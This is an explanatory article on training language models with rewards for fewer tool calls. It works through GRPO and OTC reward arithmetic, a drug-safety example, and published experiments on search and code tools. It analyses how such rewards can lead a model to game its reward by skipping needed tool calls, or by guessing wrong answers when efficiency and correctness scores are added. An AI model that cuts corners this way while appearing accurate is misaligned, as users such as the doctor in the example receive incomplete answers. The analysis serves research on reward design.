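# Training Language Models to Make Fewer Tool Calls: How It Can Cause Underuse, and Training for Comprehensive Tool Use

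## What tool calls are and why developers try to reduce them

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text. On its own it cannot look up today's prices or a hospital's records, and it is unreliable at long arithmetic. Developers therefore connect models to outside programs such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. A tool call is a structured request that the model sends to one of these programs, which then returns a result to the model.

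Models with tools often call them needlessly, which wastes money and time. Since about 2025, researchers have trained models with a higher reward for reaching a correct answer in few calls than for reaching the same answer in many. The savings can be large, but a model trained this way may also skip calls it needs. This problem is easiest to overlook on tasks whose complete answer depends on many sources, because a model that stops early can still produce an answer that looks right.

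### How a tool call works

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer supplies a description of each tool and its inputs, and the model chooses when to request one. The developer's application, not the model, then runs the tool and sends back the output, though Anthropic's servers do this for a few tools, such as web search. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

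Take an invented case. A doctor asks an assistant whether a certain drug is safe for a 74-year-old patient with weak kidneys who already takes a blood thinner. The assistant can query five databases: official product labels, known drug interactions, side-effect reports, clinical trial results, and regulators' safety notices. Its work might begin like this:

1. The model receives the question along with descriptions of the five tools.
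2. It emits a request with the fields that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists: an identifier, the tool's name (product labels) and an input (the drug's name and "kidney impairment").
3. The application runs the query and returns the matching text under the same identifier: halve the dose in moderate impairment.
4. The model, with that text now part of its input, either answers or emits another request.

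Step 4 determines how complete the answer is. "Yes, at half the usual dose" is a plausible short answer and may well match the grader's reference answer. But the other sources contain warnings that can't be inferred from the label text. The interactions database records that the drug strengthens the blood thinner. The side-effect reports include a cluster of bleeds in patients over 70, the trials enrolled nobody that old, and last month a regulator advised regular blood tests.

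### How models learn to call tools

Early systems relied on instructions in the prompt. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from prompting to supervised fine-tuning in 2023 and 2024, and then to reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example traces recorded by people or generated by stronger models, then adjust the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that it becomes more likely to produce the same words and calls at the same points. This teaches the format of a call well. But according to Hu and colleagues, developers moved on to reinforcement learning because imitating fixed examples gives a model little practice in exploring or recovering from errors.

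In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores each attempt. A complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer, is called a rollout. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. It is typically 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The predominant algorithm in recent work on tool-using models, according to Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each task it samples a group of rollouts from the current model and compares them with one another:

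advantage = (the rollout's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If three of eight rollouts answer correctly, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The update applies to the text the model wrote, including its tool requests, but not to the text the tools returned.

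This calculation does not include the number of calls, so two correct rollouts in the same group both receive +1.29 even if one searched once and the other searched nine times.

### Overuse and underuse

Overuse means making tool calls that the task did not need, given what the model could do without them. Underuse, or under-invocation, means leaving out calls that would have made the answer more correct or more complete. An early description of the overuse problem came in February 2025 with SMART, a method that fine-tunes models on a purpose-built dataset. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method as training models to call tools only for knowledge they do not already have. The SMART models used tools 24% less while their overall performance rose by more than 37%, so reducing tool calls appeared to have no downside.

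Whether a call is needed depends on the model as well as the question. Wang and colleagues assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls to answer a given question correctly, and that this minimum is sometimes zero. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured a similar kind of need. They asked a model each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were right. Then they gave the model the tool and recorded whether it made a call. Which questions required a tool differed considerably among four small open models. A single model could also overuse one tool and underuse another. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, called a calculator needlessly on 38.2% of arithmetic problems, but on factual questions it skipped needed searches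 more often than it made unneeded ones.

All of this counts a tool call as needed only if the model can't answer correctly without it, which is too narrow for the drug-safety case. Four of the five queries are overuse if a grader checks only for "yes, at half the dose", but leaving them out is underuse if the grader wants everything the doctor should know. The same trace can therefore be judged differently depending on the standard for the answer. Most research on reducing tool calls uses questions with one short answer, where the two standards rarely lead to different judgments.

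### Why developers want fewer calls

Running a language model on its own costs roughly the price per token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens it generates. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for tools, memory and retries when the model works as an agent, in repeated steps of reasoning and action. A tool call adds more than the tool's own fee, because the result stays in the model's input and the model processes it again on every later turn. An early, useless call therefore adds to the cost of every turn after it, as *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

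Ye and colleagues also tried to measure how many tool calls were unnecessary. They examined 221 traces from two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require several kinds of tool. In 82.8% of the traces, at least one call could be removed or merged with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. Of all calls, 68.0% were removable in this sense. The judging procedure used the whole trace, but a model choosing its next search doesn't have the later results, so this figure probably overstates how many calls a model could save in practice. Some traces had the opposite problem, in which a useful clue appeared and the model never followed it up. This was more closely associated with wrong answers than uninformative calls were, which were the most common kind of waste.

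Tool calls also add delay. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic warns that every call adds at least one round trip, and that on light tasks the overhead can exceed the work itself. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 0.97 seconds for a call to a stand-in tool and 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model. Most of the wait thus comes from running the model again to read the result. On those figures, the four remaining drug databases would add about 21 seconds if the model queried them one by one, and much less if it requested all four together. Real tools can be far slower than the stand-in. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool wait of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds.

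More searching also stops improving accuracy at some point, at least on questions with short answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini could search up to 19 times per question. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while the cost per correct response kept rising. This measure treats a response as either right or wrong, so any thoroughness beyond the reference answer adds to the cost without counting as a benefit.

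Some calls make a model's answers worse, because results can be irrelevant or misleading. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable ones, where the right response is to decline or ask for clarification, it lowered the success rate from 54.7% to 47.7%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise finds that calls tend to help where a model does poorly alone and can hurt where it already does well. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern with a Python interpreter. On school-level maths problems that models could mostly solve unaided, access to the tool lowered average accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the class of model. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the paper appears to use the same unaided runs both to sort problems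 into easy and hard and to calculate the baseline score.

The last worry is that a model that can always look things up or run code may fail to develop its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues borrowed the term "cognitive offloading" for this. Their main evidence is that, under outcome rewards alone, a 7-billion-parameter model searched more than a 3-billion one on the same factual questions, 3.28 times per question against 1.74, although the larger model should have needed less help. The gap shrank to 1.70 against 1.43 when GRPO replaced an older training algorithm. Call counts are also an indirect sign of lost reasoning, and the conference version of their paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, makes the claim more cautiously in its abstract, where training "may also shift reliance" towards tools. Taking the tools away is a more direct test. In *AdaTIR* (2026), a model trained to make fewer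 calls still outperformed the models it was compared with when it could make none.

Telling a model to make fewer tool calls would be easier than retraining it. But *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that instructing models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed their behaviour, which is why developers are interested in training them with rewards instead.

### What outcome rewards do to the number of calls

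If a correct answer earns the same however many calls it took, a model has no reason to economise. Zeng and colleagues express this as an inequality. A call is worth making when

gain in the probability of a correct answer > (λ ÷ R) × extra cost of the call

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. An outcome reward sets λ to zero. Any gain then justifies a call, even one of 0.0001.

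To test whether models drift this way, they trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, using an algorithm similar to GRPO. The models worked on maths problems and could call a Python interpreter in up to 16 turns per rollout. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 turns with tool calls per problem to 6.8.

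A rise in tool calls does not by itself prove waste, so Zeng and colleagues also estimated a reasonable upper bound, which they call tool@1024. They took each model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, found the largest number of calls that a correct solution required on each problem, and averaged these numbers across problems. Each of the three models exceeded its bound during training.

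The bound is open to challenge because it comes from a weaker model, and the problems that this model could solve may have been the ones that needed less computation. Some of the added calls were surely useful, since the 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.4% before either stage of training to 40.0% afterwards. A follow-up gives better evidence that many calls were unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues continued training, but deducted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for every call. The 7B model's average across three benchmarks fell from 5.1 calls to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A 32B model went from 2.8 calls to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly. Most of those calls, then, were not needed to get the answer right. As Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, all of these results come from mathematics with a code interpreter, and a maths answer does not become more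 complete when the model consults another source.

Chen and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model used its search tool more as GRPO training went on. They grouped questions that the model answered correctly early in training by whether it had used zero, one or two searches, then checked the same questions 220 training steps later. The model searched more in every group, and some of its answers had become wrong after misleading results. Greater difficulty cannot explain the increase, because the model could already solve these questions. Chance may explain a little of it, since questions chosen for an unusually low number of searches will tend to have a higher number next time.

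The number of calls does not always grow, however. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, models trained with outcome rewards searched an average of 3.16 times on questions that require several linked facts, against 3.43 for the same model given only a prompt. Zeng and colleagues' 32B model halved its calls on easy school maths. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), where the tools help a model analyse images, calls fell during reinforcement learning from about 0.63 per task to between 0.10 and 0.12. These results are consistent with the inequality, because when λ is zero, a call that adds nothing to accuracy is neither encouraged nor discouraged, and one that lowers accuracy loses reward. An outcome reward does not penalise calls themselves, so whether their number rises or falls seems to depend on how much the tool helps.

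Wang and colleagues proposed giving a correct rollout a smaller reward the more tool calls it made beyond the fewest that had already produced a correct answer to the same question.

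## How a reward for few tool calls can teach a model to call too little

Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC) adjusts its penalty to each question, so it is a fairer test of rewarding fewer tool calls than a fixed penalty per call. Its formula can still lead a model to underuse tools, and cruder penalties can do so more easily.

### OTC's reward

The reward depends on n, the minimum number of calls that Wang and colleagues assume a model needs for a given question. Nobody knows n beforehand. The version of OTC built on GRPO therefore estimates it, by taking the fewest calls in any rollout that reached the right answer. A wrong rollout earns 0. In simplified form, a correct rollout with m calls earns:

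- sin(πm ÷ (m + n)) when n is 1 or more
- cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)) when n is 0

The constant c controls how fast the reward falls. In the search experiments it was 4, the maximum number of calls per rollout. Both expressions equal 1 when m equals n, and shrink as m grows. With n = 1, a correct answer earns 1 after one call, 0.87 after two, 0.71 after three and 0.59 after four. Extra calls reduce the reward less on questions that need many calls. With n = 4, a correct answer after six calls still earns 0.95.

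A second version uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has only one rollout per question in each training step and so has no group from which to estimate n. It therefore applies the cosine formula to every question as if n were 0. A correct answer that required three searches then gets a reward of 0.59. This is a uniform penalty, meaning that tool calls reduce the reward by the same rule on every task, however hard or broad.

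### Correct rollouts with negative advantages

Suppose a model attempts the doctor's drug-safety question four times. Each rollout ends with "yes, at half the usual dose", and the grader marks all four correct. Two rollouts consulted only the product labels, one queried three databases and one queried four. The fewest calls in a correct rollout is 1, so OTC sets n to 1.

| Calls made | Advantage under an outcome reward | OTC reward | Advantage under OTC |
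|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.30 |

The mean reward is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Training on this group with an outcome reward would leave the model unchanged. OTC makes the two thorough rollouts less likely, although both were correct, and also makes the model less likely to write the query that found the interaction with the blood thinner.

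*AdaTIR* identified this problem, in which a penalty on calls gives a correct rollout a negative advantage, and named it sign reversal. It becomes more common as training raises the share of correct rollouts. Wrong rollouts score zero, which lowers the group's mean reward and tends to keep correct rollouts above it. Adding four wrong rollouts to the group above would raise the advantage of the four-call rollout from −1.30 to +0.41. If the correct rollouts keep the same mix of call counts, the four-call rollout's advantage turns negative once about 71% of the group is correct, and the three-call rollout's at about 86%. The pressure against extra calls is therefore strongest on the questions the model already answers well.

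When every answer in a group is correct, a smaller penalty does little to solve this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks along with the penalty. *TAR* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of the penalty almost cancels out in such a group. Cutting the penalties in the table to a hundredth of their size would give rewards of 1, 1, 0.997 and 0.996, and the same four advantages. The penalty would have a weaker effect only if it were close in size to the small constant developers add to the denominator.

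The same cancellation undoes OTC's leniency on questions that need many calls. If four correct rollouts make 4, 4, 6 and 7 calls, the last earns a reward of 0.91, a deduction of only 9%. Yet its advantage is −1.47, which is lower than the −1.30 that followed a deduction of 41%. The advantage is lowest when only one rollout makes extra calls. If fifteen of sixteen correct rollouts make one call and the other makes two, that one gets an advantage of −3.87, whatever the size of the penalty.

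Xu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with three existing penalties at several strengths. Even at the weakest settings, the share of questions on which the model searched fell from 98.7% to between 33% and 47%, and accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. These results are consistent with the proof but do not isolate the effect it describes, because the cancellation does not hold for one of the three penalties, which used a different denominator.

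When one call is enough, sign reversal is useful to a developer who wants fewer calls, because it makes the four-call rollout rarer. But it can lead to underuse if the one-call rollouts were right by luck, or if the extra calls found something that the grader did not score. The habit of making few calls may also carry over to harder questions, since the same weights produce the model's behaviour on all of them. The sign reversal follows from the published formulas, but this carry-over is a hypothesis that only training experiments can settle.

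### Paying for wrong answers

OTC multiplies its efficiency score by its correctness score, so a wrong answer earns nothing no matter how few calls the model made. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two scores. They report that the model then earned higher rewards by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

Suppose the model never gets a hard question right without tools, but gets it right 30% of the time after four searches. With n = 0 and c = 4, the efficiency score is 1 for no calls and 0.5 for four.

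| | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for four searches |
|---|---|---|
| Scores multiplied | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Scores added | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.30 + 0.5 = 0.80 |

To maximize its reward, the model should search when the correctness and efficiency scores are multiplied, even though it usually fails, but give a wrong answer immediately when they are added. Adding the scores does the most damage on the hardest questions, where the efficiency score is the only part of the reward that the model can reliably obtain.

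Adding an efficiency term to the reward can cause this problem only if the term still applies when the answer is wrong. *AdaTIR* subtracts its penalty from the reward only when the answer is correct, so making fewer calls does not raise the reward for a wrong answer.

A charge on every rollout, right or wrong, has a clear break-even point. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, derive it for a system that answers questions about live video. The system can answer from recent frames, or it can first zoom in, retrieve an earlier clip or wait for more footage. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses a fixed amount. Tools have a lower expected reward than direct answers whenever

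gain in accuracy < cost of the tool ÷ (1 + penalty for a wrong answer)

In the main experiments, the maximum penalty for using a tool was 0.03 and the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.5, so using the most heavily penalized tool increased the expected reward only if it raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. This threshold is small, but it is no lower on questions the model has no chance of answering correctly without the tool.

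OTC's multiplication has its own problem when developers add a small reward for an answer in the required format, as many do and as Wang and colleagues allow. A wrong but well-formatted answer then earns the format reward times the efficiency score, so it earns more with fewer calls. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because failing with fewer calls is better than failing with more, and because correct answers still earn far more. In a group with no correct answers, however, every rollout has the same base reward. The cancellation that Xu and colleagues proved therefore applies here too, and even a tiny format reward produces full-sized advantages for the failures with the fewest calls. The model may have failed some of those questions because it searched too little. This problem is deduced from the two papers' formulas and is not an experimental finding.

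### Lucky guesses

OTC estimates n from a single correct rollout. If one rollout guesses the answer without searching, n becomes 0, even if guessing would fail nine times out of ten. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten attempts without it were correct.

Such guesses may not be rare. Wang and colleagues list results for Qwen2.5 models that reasoned without a search engine. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the reference answer to 27.0% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 24.2% of those in HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts. Some of these correct answers reflect solid knowledge and others luck, and the averages don't separate them.

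The more passes training makes over the data, the more likely a lucky guess is to lower n. OTC can store the lowest n it has found for a question and carry it through later passes, lowering it whenever a correct rollout uses fewer calls. Wang and colleagues used this version because it trained more stably and worked better. As they describe it, the stored value never rises. Suppose the model guesses the answer to a question correctly one time in ten, and five rollouts in each pass skip the search. The chance that n has dropped to 0 is 41% after one pass and 79% after three.

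GRPO reduces the effect of a stale n because it compares rollouts only with others in the same group. If every correct rollout makes two calls, their advantages are the same whether each earns 1 or 0.71. But n also affects how steeply the reward falls between one call count and another. Suppose that in a later group of eight, no rollout guesses, four are correct after two calls, three are correct after four, and one is wrong. With n = 2, the four-call rollouts have an advantage of +0.13. If a lucky guess in an earlier pass has set n to 0, their advantage is −0.18, so training discourages these three correct rollouts instead of reinforcing them.

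*AdaTIR* also criticises the group minimum as a biased estimate, but for the opposite reason, that it lets redundant calls persist. The estimate of n can be too high if no sampled rollout happens to succeed with few calls, and too low if one does so by luck. The first problem is AdaTIR's published criticism, while the second is inferred from OTC's procedure.

A lucky guess does not by itself make guessing the better policy, because the other guesses fail and earn nothing. Xu and colleagues work out the balance for a penalty that applies only to correct answers. Let p₀ be the accuracy without search, p₁ the accuracy with it, and λ the share of the reward that a correct answer loses for searching. Searching has the higher expected reward only if

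p₁ − p₀ > λ × p₁

With OTC's reward for n = 0 and c = 4, this gives the accuracy that a model must exceed with search before searching pays better than guessing:

| Searches | Reward if correct | Guess right 5% of the time | Guess right 20% | Guess right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 6% | 23% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7% | 28% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 9% | 34% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10% | 40% | 100% |

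The penalty hardly matters for questions whose answer is a specific name or date, because a guess seldom succeeds. It matters more for yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this drug safe for my patient?" If a guess is right half the time, a model that searches four times cannot earn a higher average reward than one that guesses, even if searching always leads to the correct answer. These figures compare average rewards and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so they indicate the direction of the pressure but not its exact strength.

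Li and colleagues observed a related problem with video. Blurry frames were often good enough to guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so a closer look didn't seem worthwhile.

### Calls that training no longer samples

A model trained with GRPO can learn that a call is useful only if some rollouts in a group make it and others do not. As calls become rarer, fewer groups contain both kinds. If half of all rollouts use a tool, a group of eight almost always contains at least one that does. At 10% the chance is 57%, and at 1% it is 8%. A rollout that calls the tool must also make a good query and use the result well, or the tool will appear not to help.

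The pressure on the remaining calls can grow at the same time. In the derivation by Li and colleagues, the expected advantage of a rollout that uses a tool is

−(share of direct answers) × (average reward of direct answers − average reward of tool use)

If the gap in reward stays the same while direct answers go from 50% to 90% of rollouts, training pushes down the probability of each tool-using rollout 1.8 times as hard. If the model later meets harder questions where the tool would help, it may by then almost never try it. The formula is published, but the idea that a model could get stuck this way is an inference from it.

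Several experiments show parts of this process. *ParaVT* (2026) reports early training runs in which a model that answers questions about video went from an average of 2.5 tool calls to 0 within seven training steps. A different model, Qwen2.5-VL, made no calls over 520 steps. So tool use can disappear quickly and can stay absent for a long time. But the first of these runs had no added penalty for skipping tools, and nothing indicates that a penalty for making calls caused the drop.

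In a closer test, Li and colleagues trained two models with a reward for correctness and a small penalty for visual input. They trained each model with and without an extra reward for calls whose results made the correct answer more likely. One model never zoomed in without the extra reward, but zoomed in on 12.3% of questions with it, and its overall accuracy was 62.6% instead of 57.8%. That model had zoomed in on only 0.06% of questions before training, so the extra reward may have taught it a new behaviour more than it preserved an old one. The second model is a better example of decline. It zoomed in on 25.6% of questions before training and on 15.1% after training without the extra reward.

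Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward does not penalise them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses training on final outcomes alone, with a variant of GRPO. Every call in a wrong rollout receives a negative advantage, including calls that worked properly before a later mistake in reasoning. If wrong rollouts contain more tool text per turn than correct ones, the net pressure on tool use is negative, even when most answers are right. Models often search more when they are struggling, so this may be common. In the paper's training run, the net pressure was negative in most batches, but the model kept using tools at about the same rate. The share of calls that ran successfully declined instead. Negative pressure therefore does not always reduce tool use, and when tool use does fall during training with a penalty, the penalty may not be the only cause.

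Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found that standard training on tool tasks produces very few rollouts without any calls, so the model gets little evidence about which questions it could have answered alone. They warn that a uniform penalty on calls does not supply this evidence and may suppress useful exploration on hard questions, especially when only a few rollouts in the group succeed. Training needs rollouts both with and without calls to judge whether a call is necessary, and a penalty strong enough to produce more rollouts without calls can leave too few with them.

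### Graders that check only the headline answer

The problems described so far could all show up as lower measured accuracy. But on a task that depends on many sources, a model can learn to call tools too little while its measured accuracy stays perfect.

In this version of the example with five drug databases, a complete answer draws on all five. The product labels supply 40% of the relevant facts, the interactions database 25%, the side-effect reports 15%, the trial results 12% and the regulators' notices 8%. These shares are invented, and in this example the databases do not overlap and the model queries them in the order listed. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts that the model has obtained. The table gives the total reward when a grader scores coverage and each call reduces the reward by 0.20 or 0.10, and when the grader scores only the headline answer and each call reduces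 the reward by just 0.01.

| Databases queried | Coverage | Coverage graded, cost 0.20 | Coverage graded, cost 0.10 | Headline graded, cost 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A call increases the reward only if it adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. With a penalty of 0.20 per call, the model should query the interactions database, which adds 0.25, but not the side-effect reports, which add only 0.15. The best policy is then to stop after two calls, with a coverage of 0.65, so the doctor learns about the blood thinner but not about the cluster of bleeds in patients over 70. With a penalty of 0.10, the model should stop after four calls, with a coverage of 0.92, and with any penalty below 0.08 it should query all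 five sources.

When the grader checks only for "yes, at half the dose", the product labels are enough for full marks. Further calls add nothing to the score, so any penalty per call above zero makes one call the best policy, with a coverage of 0.40. A developer who grades coverage and notices that answers have become less complete can lower the penalty. If the developer grades only the headline answer, they would see perfect accuracy and fewer calls, which looks like success, and lowering the penalty would not help unless it reached zero.

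Even without a penalty on tool calls, searching five databases would earn the model no more reward than searching one, because the grader gives no credit for the extra searches. Adding the penalty makes searching fewer databases earn more, so training steadily pushes the model to stop sooner.

The calculation also makes coverage look like a better measure than it is, because it counts every fact equally. The regulators' notices add the least, at 8%, but one of them contains last month's advice to order regular blood tests. A model that has learned to skip sources that add little on average will skip them even when they contain something this important. It has to rely on such averages because it can't check what a database contains without querying it.

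This argument about graders is a deduction, and the numbers illustrate it without testing it. *ASTRA* (2026) does offer an experimental contrast, with a reward that measures breadth directly. If a task has n required sub-tasks and the model completes k of them in c calls, the reward combines recall (k ÷ n) with precision (k ÷ c) in a standard average known as F1, which here simplifies to

reward = 2k ÷ (c + n)

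If the five databases count as five sub-tasks, a model that covers two of them in two calls earns 0.57, while one that covers all five but makes three unnecessary calls earns 0.77. Unnecessary calls still lower the reward, but stopping early lowers it more. ASTRA also shows why developers don't reward breadth alone. When the reward was based only on recall, the model made more and more calls until training collapsed.

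### When a penalty is harmless

A penalty on tool calls does not make answers worse if the calls it removes were not improving them, and this can be true of many calls. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that tool use fell towards zero during ordinary reinforcement learning on visual tasks while accuracy improved. Rewarding the model for using tools kept it calling them but raised accuracy only modestly, to 59.9% on a spatial reasoning benchmark, so losing the calls did little harm to accuracy on these tasks.

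When some calls do help, a penalty can still be safe, but more conditions must hold. The grader must give credit for the benefit of a useful call, and that credit must exceed the penalty for making the call. Wrong answers must not receive a higher reward for using fewer calls. Training must also keep sampling rollouts both with and without the tool. If the grader accepted the doctor's answer only when it contained the facts from all five databases, OTC would set n to 5, and a five-call answer would receive the full reward. In practice, though, complete answers might be so rare at first that the model would have little to learn from.

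Following earlier work on shortening models' reasoning, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model which maximises their reward is as accurate as the model which maximises accuracy alone. The accuracy in their conclusion is 1, meaning that every answer is correct. The argument is sound for a model that can always answer correctly with n calls, because no trade-off between accuracy and fewer calls remains. Real models fall well short of that, and the best HotpotQA score in Wang and colleagues' experiments was about 39%. When accuracy depends on how much the model searches, the condition from Xu and colleagues applies instead, and the less accurate policy can earn the highest reward. For example, a model that is right 50% of the time by guessing and 90% after four searches would earn 0.50 on average for guessing and 0.45 for searching.

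Stable overall accuracy is also weak evidence that a penalty has removed only needless calls. *AdaTIR* compared the causes of errors in an ordinary GRPO model and a model trained with AdaTIR's milder penalty. On AIME problems, failure to use the tool caused 8.1% of the GRPO model's errors and 26.5% of the AdaTIR model's, while misleading tool output caused 57.7% and 38.2%. On school-level problems, the share caused by not using the tool was 32.8% for the GRPO model and 91.6% for the AdaTIR model. These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates, and the larger AdaTIR model made fewer errors overall on both the school-level problems and the 2024 AIME. A model can therefore become more accurate on average while a larger share of its remaining errors comes from not calling the tool when it should have.

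## Training experiments with a uniform penalty on tool calls

Researchers can test whether a reward for fewer tool calls teaches a model to call too little by training models with and without the reward, then comparing their calls and answers. Wang and colleagues did this with both versions of OTC. The PPO version applies a uniform penalty, while the GRPO version adjusts to each question but still penalises extra calls on hard ones.

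### How Wang and colleagues tested OTC

The researchers trained general Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use a search engine, and maths-specialised Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to run code. For comparison, they re-ran two existing training recipes that reward only correct answers, Search-R1 for search and ToRL for code. A model could search up to four times per question, or run code up to three times.

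Wang and colleagues trained the search models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on both and on five other sets of factual questions. They measured exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer is the same as a reference answer. They also changed the Search-R1 prompt, telling the model that it could search if it lacked knowledge and should "make every search call count". Some of the reduction in searches may come from these instructions rather than the reward.

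### Search: large savings, mixed accuracy

The headline result is a 68.3% cut in searches by the 7B model trained with PPO. On Natural Questions, it went from 3.28 searches per question to 1.04, while its accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%, so most of its searches on these questions had not improved its accuracy.

The baseline was unusually wasteful, though. On two benchmarks the same Search-R1 model averaged slightly more than the nominal limit of four searches, so it was searching about as often as it could. OTC cut searches on Natural Questions by 41.7% compared with a 7B Search-R1 model trained with GRPO. *AdaTIR* reports another Search-R1 run, using GRPO on a 3B model, that settled at 1.00 searches per question without any penalty. Wang and colleagues' own 3B baseline made 1.43, which OTC reduced to 1.01. The reduction from a penalty therefore depends a good deal on how often the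 model searches when trained without one.

The table compares each OTC model with the Search-R1 model trained with the same algorithm. 2Wiki questions link facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, accuracy (%) | Searches | 2Wiki, accuracy (%) | Searches | Benchmarks up / down / level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 25.8 → 23.5 | 1.68 → 1.05 | 0 / 6 / 1 |
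| 3B, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 25.7 → 34.1 | 1.99 → 1.56 | 7 / 0 / 0 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 32.6 → 36.3 | 4.12 → 1.87 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.0 → 31.1 | 2.52 → 0.94 | 5 / 1 / 1 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 28 comparisons and fell in 8, which suggests that penalising calls does not always damage answers. Wang and colleagues claim comparable accuracy, "especially for the larger models", in the abstract of the conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*. That qualification fits the PPO results but not the GRPO ones, where the smaller model gained more. They also found that GRPO training broke down later with OTC, so some of the GRPO gains may come from steadier training rather than fewer searches.

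Two of the four models nevertheless seem to underuse search. The 3B model trained with PPO averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on every benchmark, whether the questions required one fact or several linked ones, and its accuracy fell on six of the seven benchmarks.

The 7B model trained with GRPO averaged less than one search per question on 2Wiki, where each question needs at least two facts. On all four benchmarks whose questions require linking facts, the 7B PPO model searched more (1.5 to 1.9 times per question, against 0.8 to 1.2 for GRPO) and scored higher. On the three benchmarks whose questions mostly need a single fact, the two models scored within 3 percentage points of each other. The choice of algorithm could explain part of the score gap on the linked-fact benchmarks, but on 2Wiki the GRPO model was 1.4 points ahead before OTC and 5.2 points behind afterwards.

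The results on Bamboogle, a small set of linked-fact questions, deserve less trust. Wang and colleagues list the same accuracy and the same number of searches, to three decimal places, for the 3B and 7B versions of Search-R1 trained with GRPO, which may be a copying error.

### Questions won and lost

An average can stay the same even when many individual results change, so Wang and colleagues counted the questions that an OTC model answered correctly and the baseline did not, and those that the baseline answered correctly and the OTC model did not. They used Search-R1 trained with PPO as the baseline for every row.

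| OTC model | Natural Questions, won (%) | Lost (%) | HotpotQA, won (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 4.60 | 7.67 | 4.30 | 6.34 |
| 3B, GRPO | 6.15 | 3.85 | 11.89 | 4.07 |
| 7B, PPO | 6.45 | 6.92 | 8.60 | 8.68 |
| 7B, GRPO | 7.26 | 10.69 | 8.15 | 11.98 |

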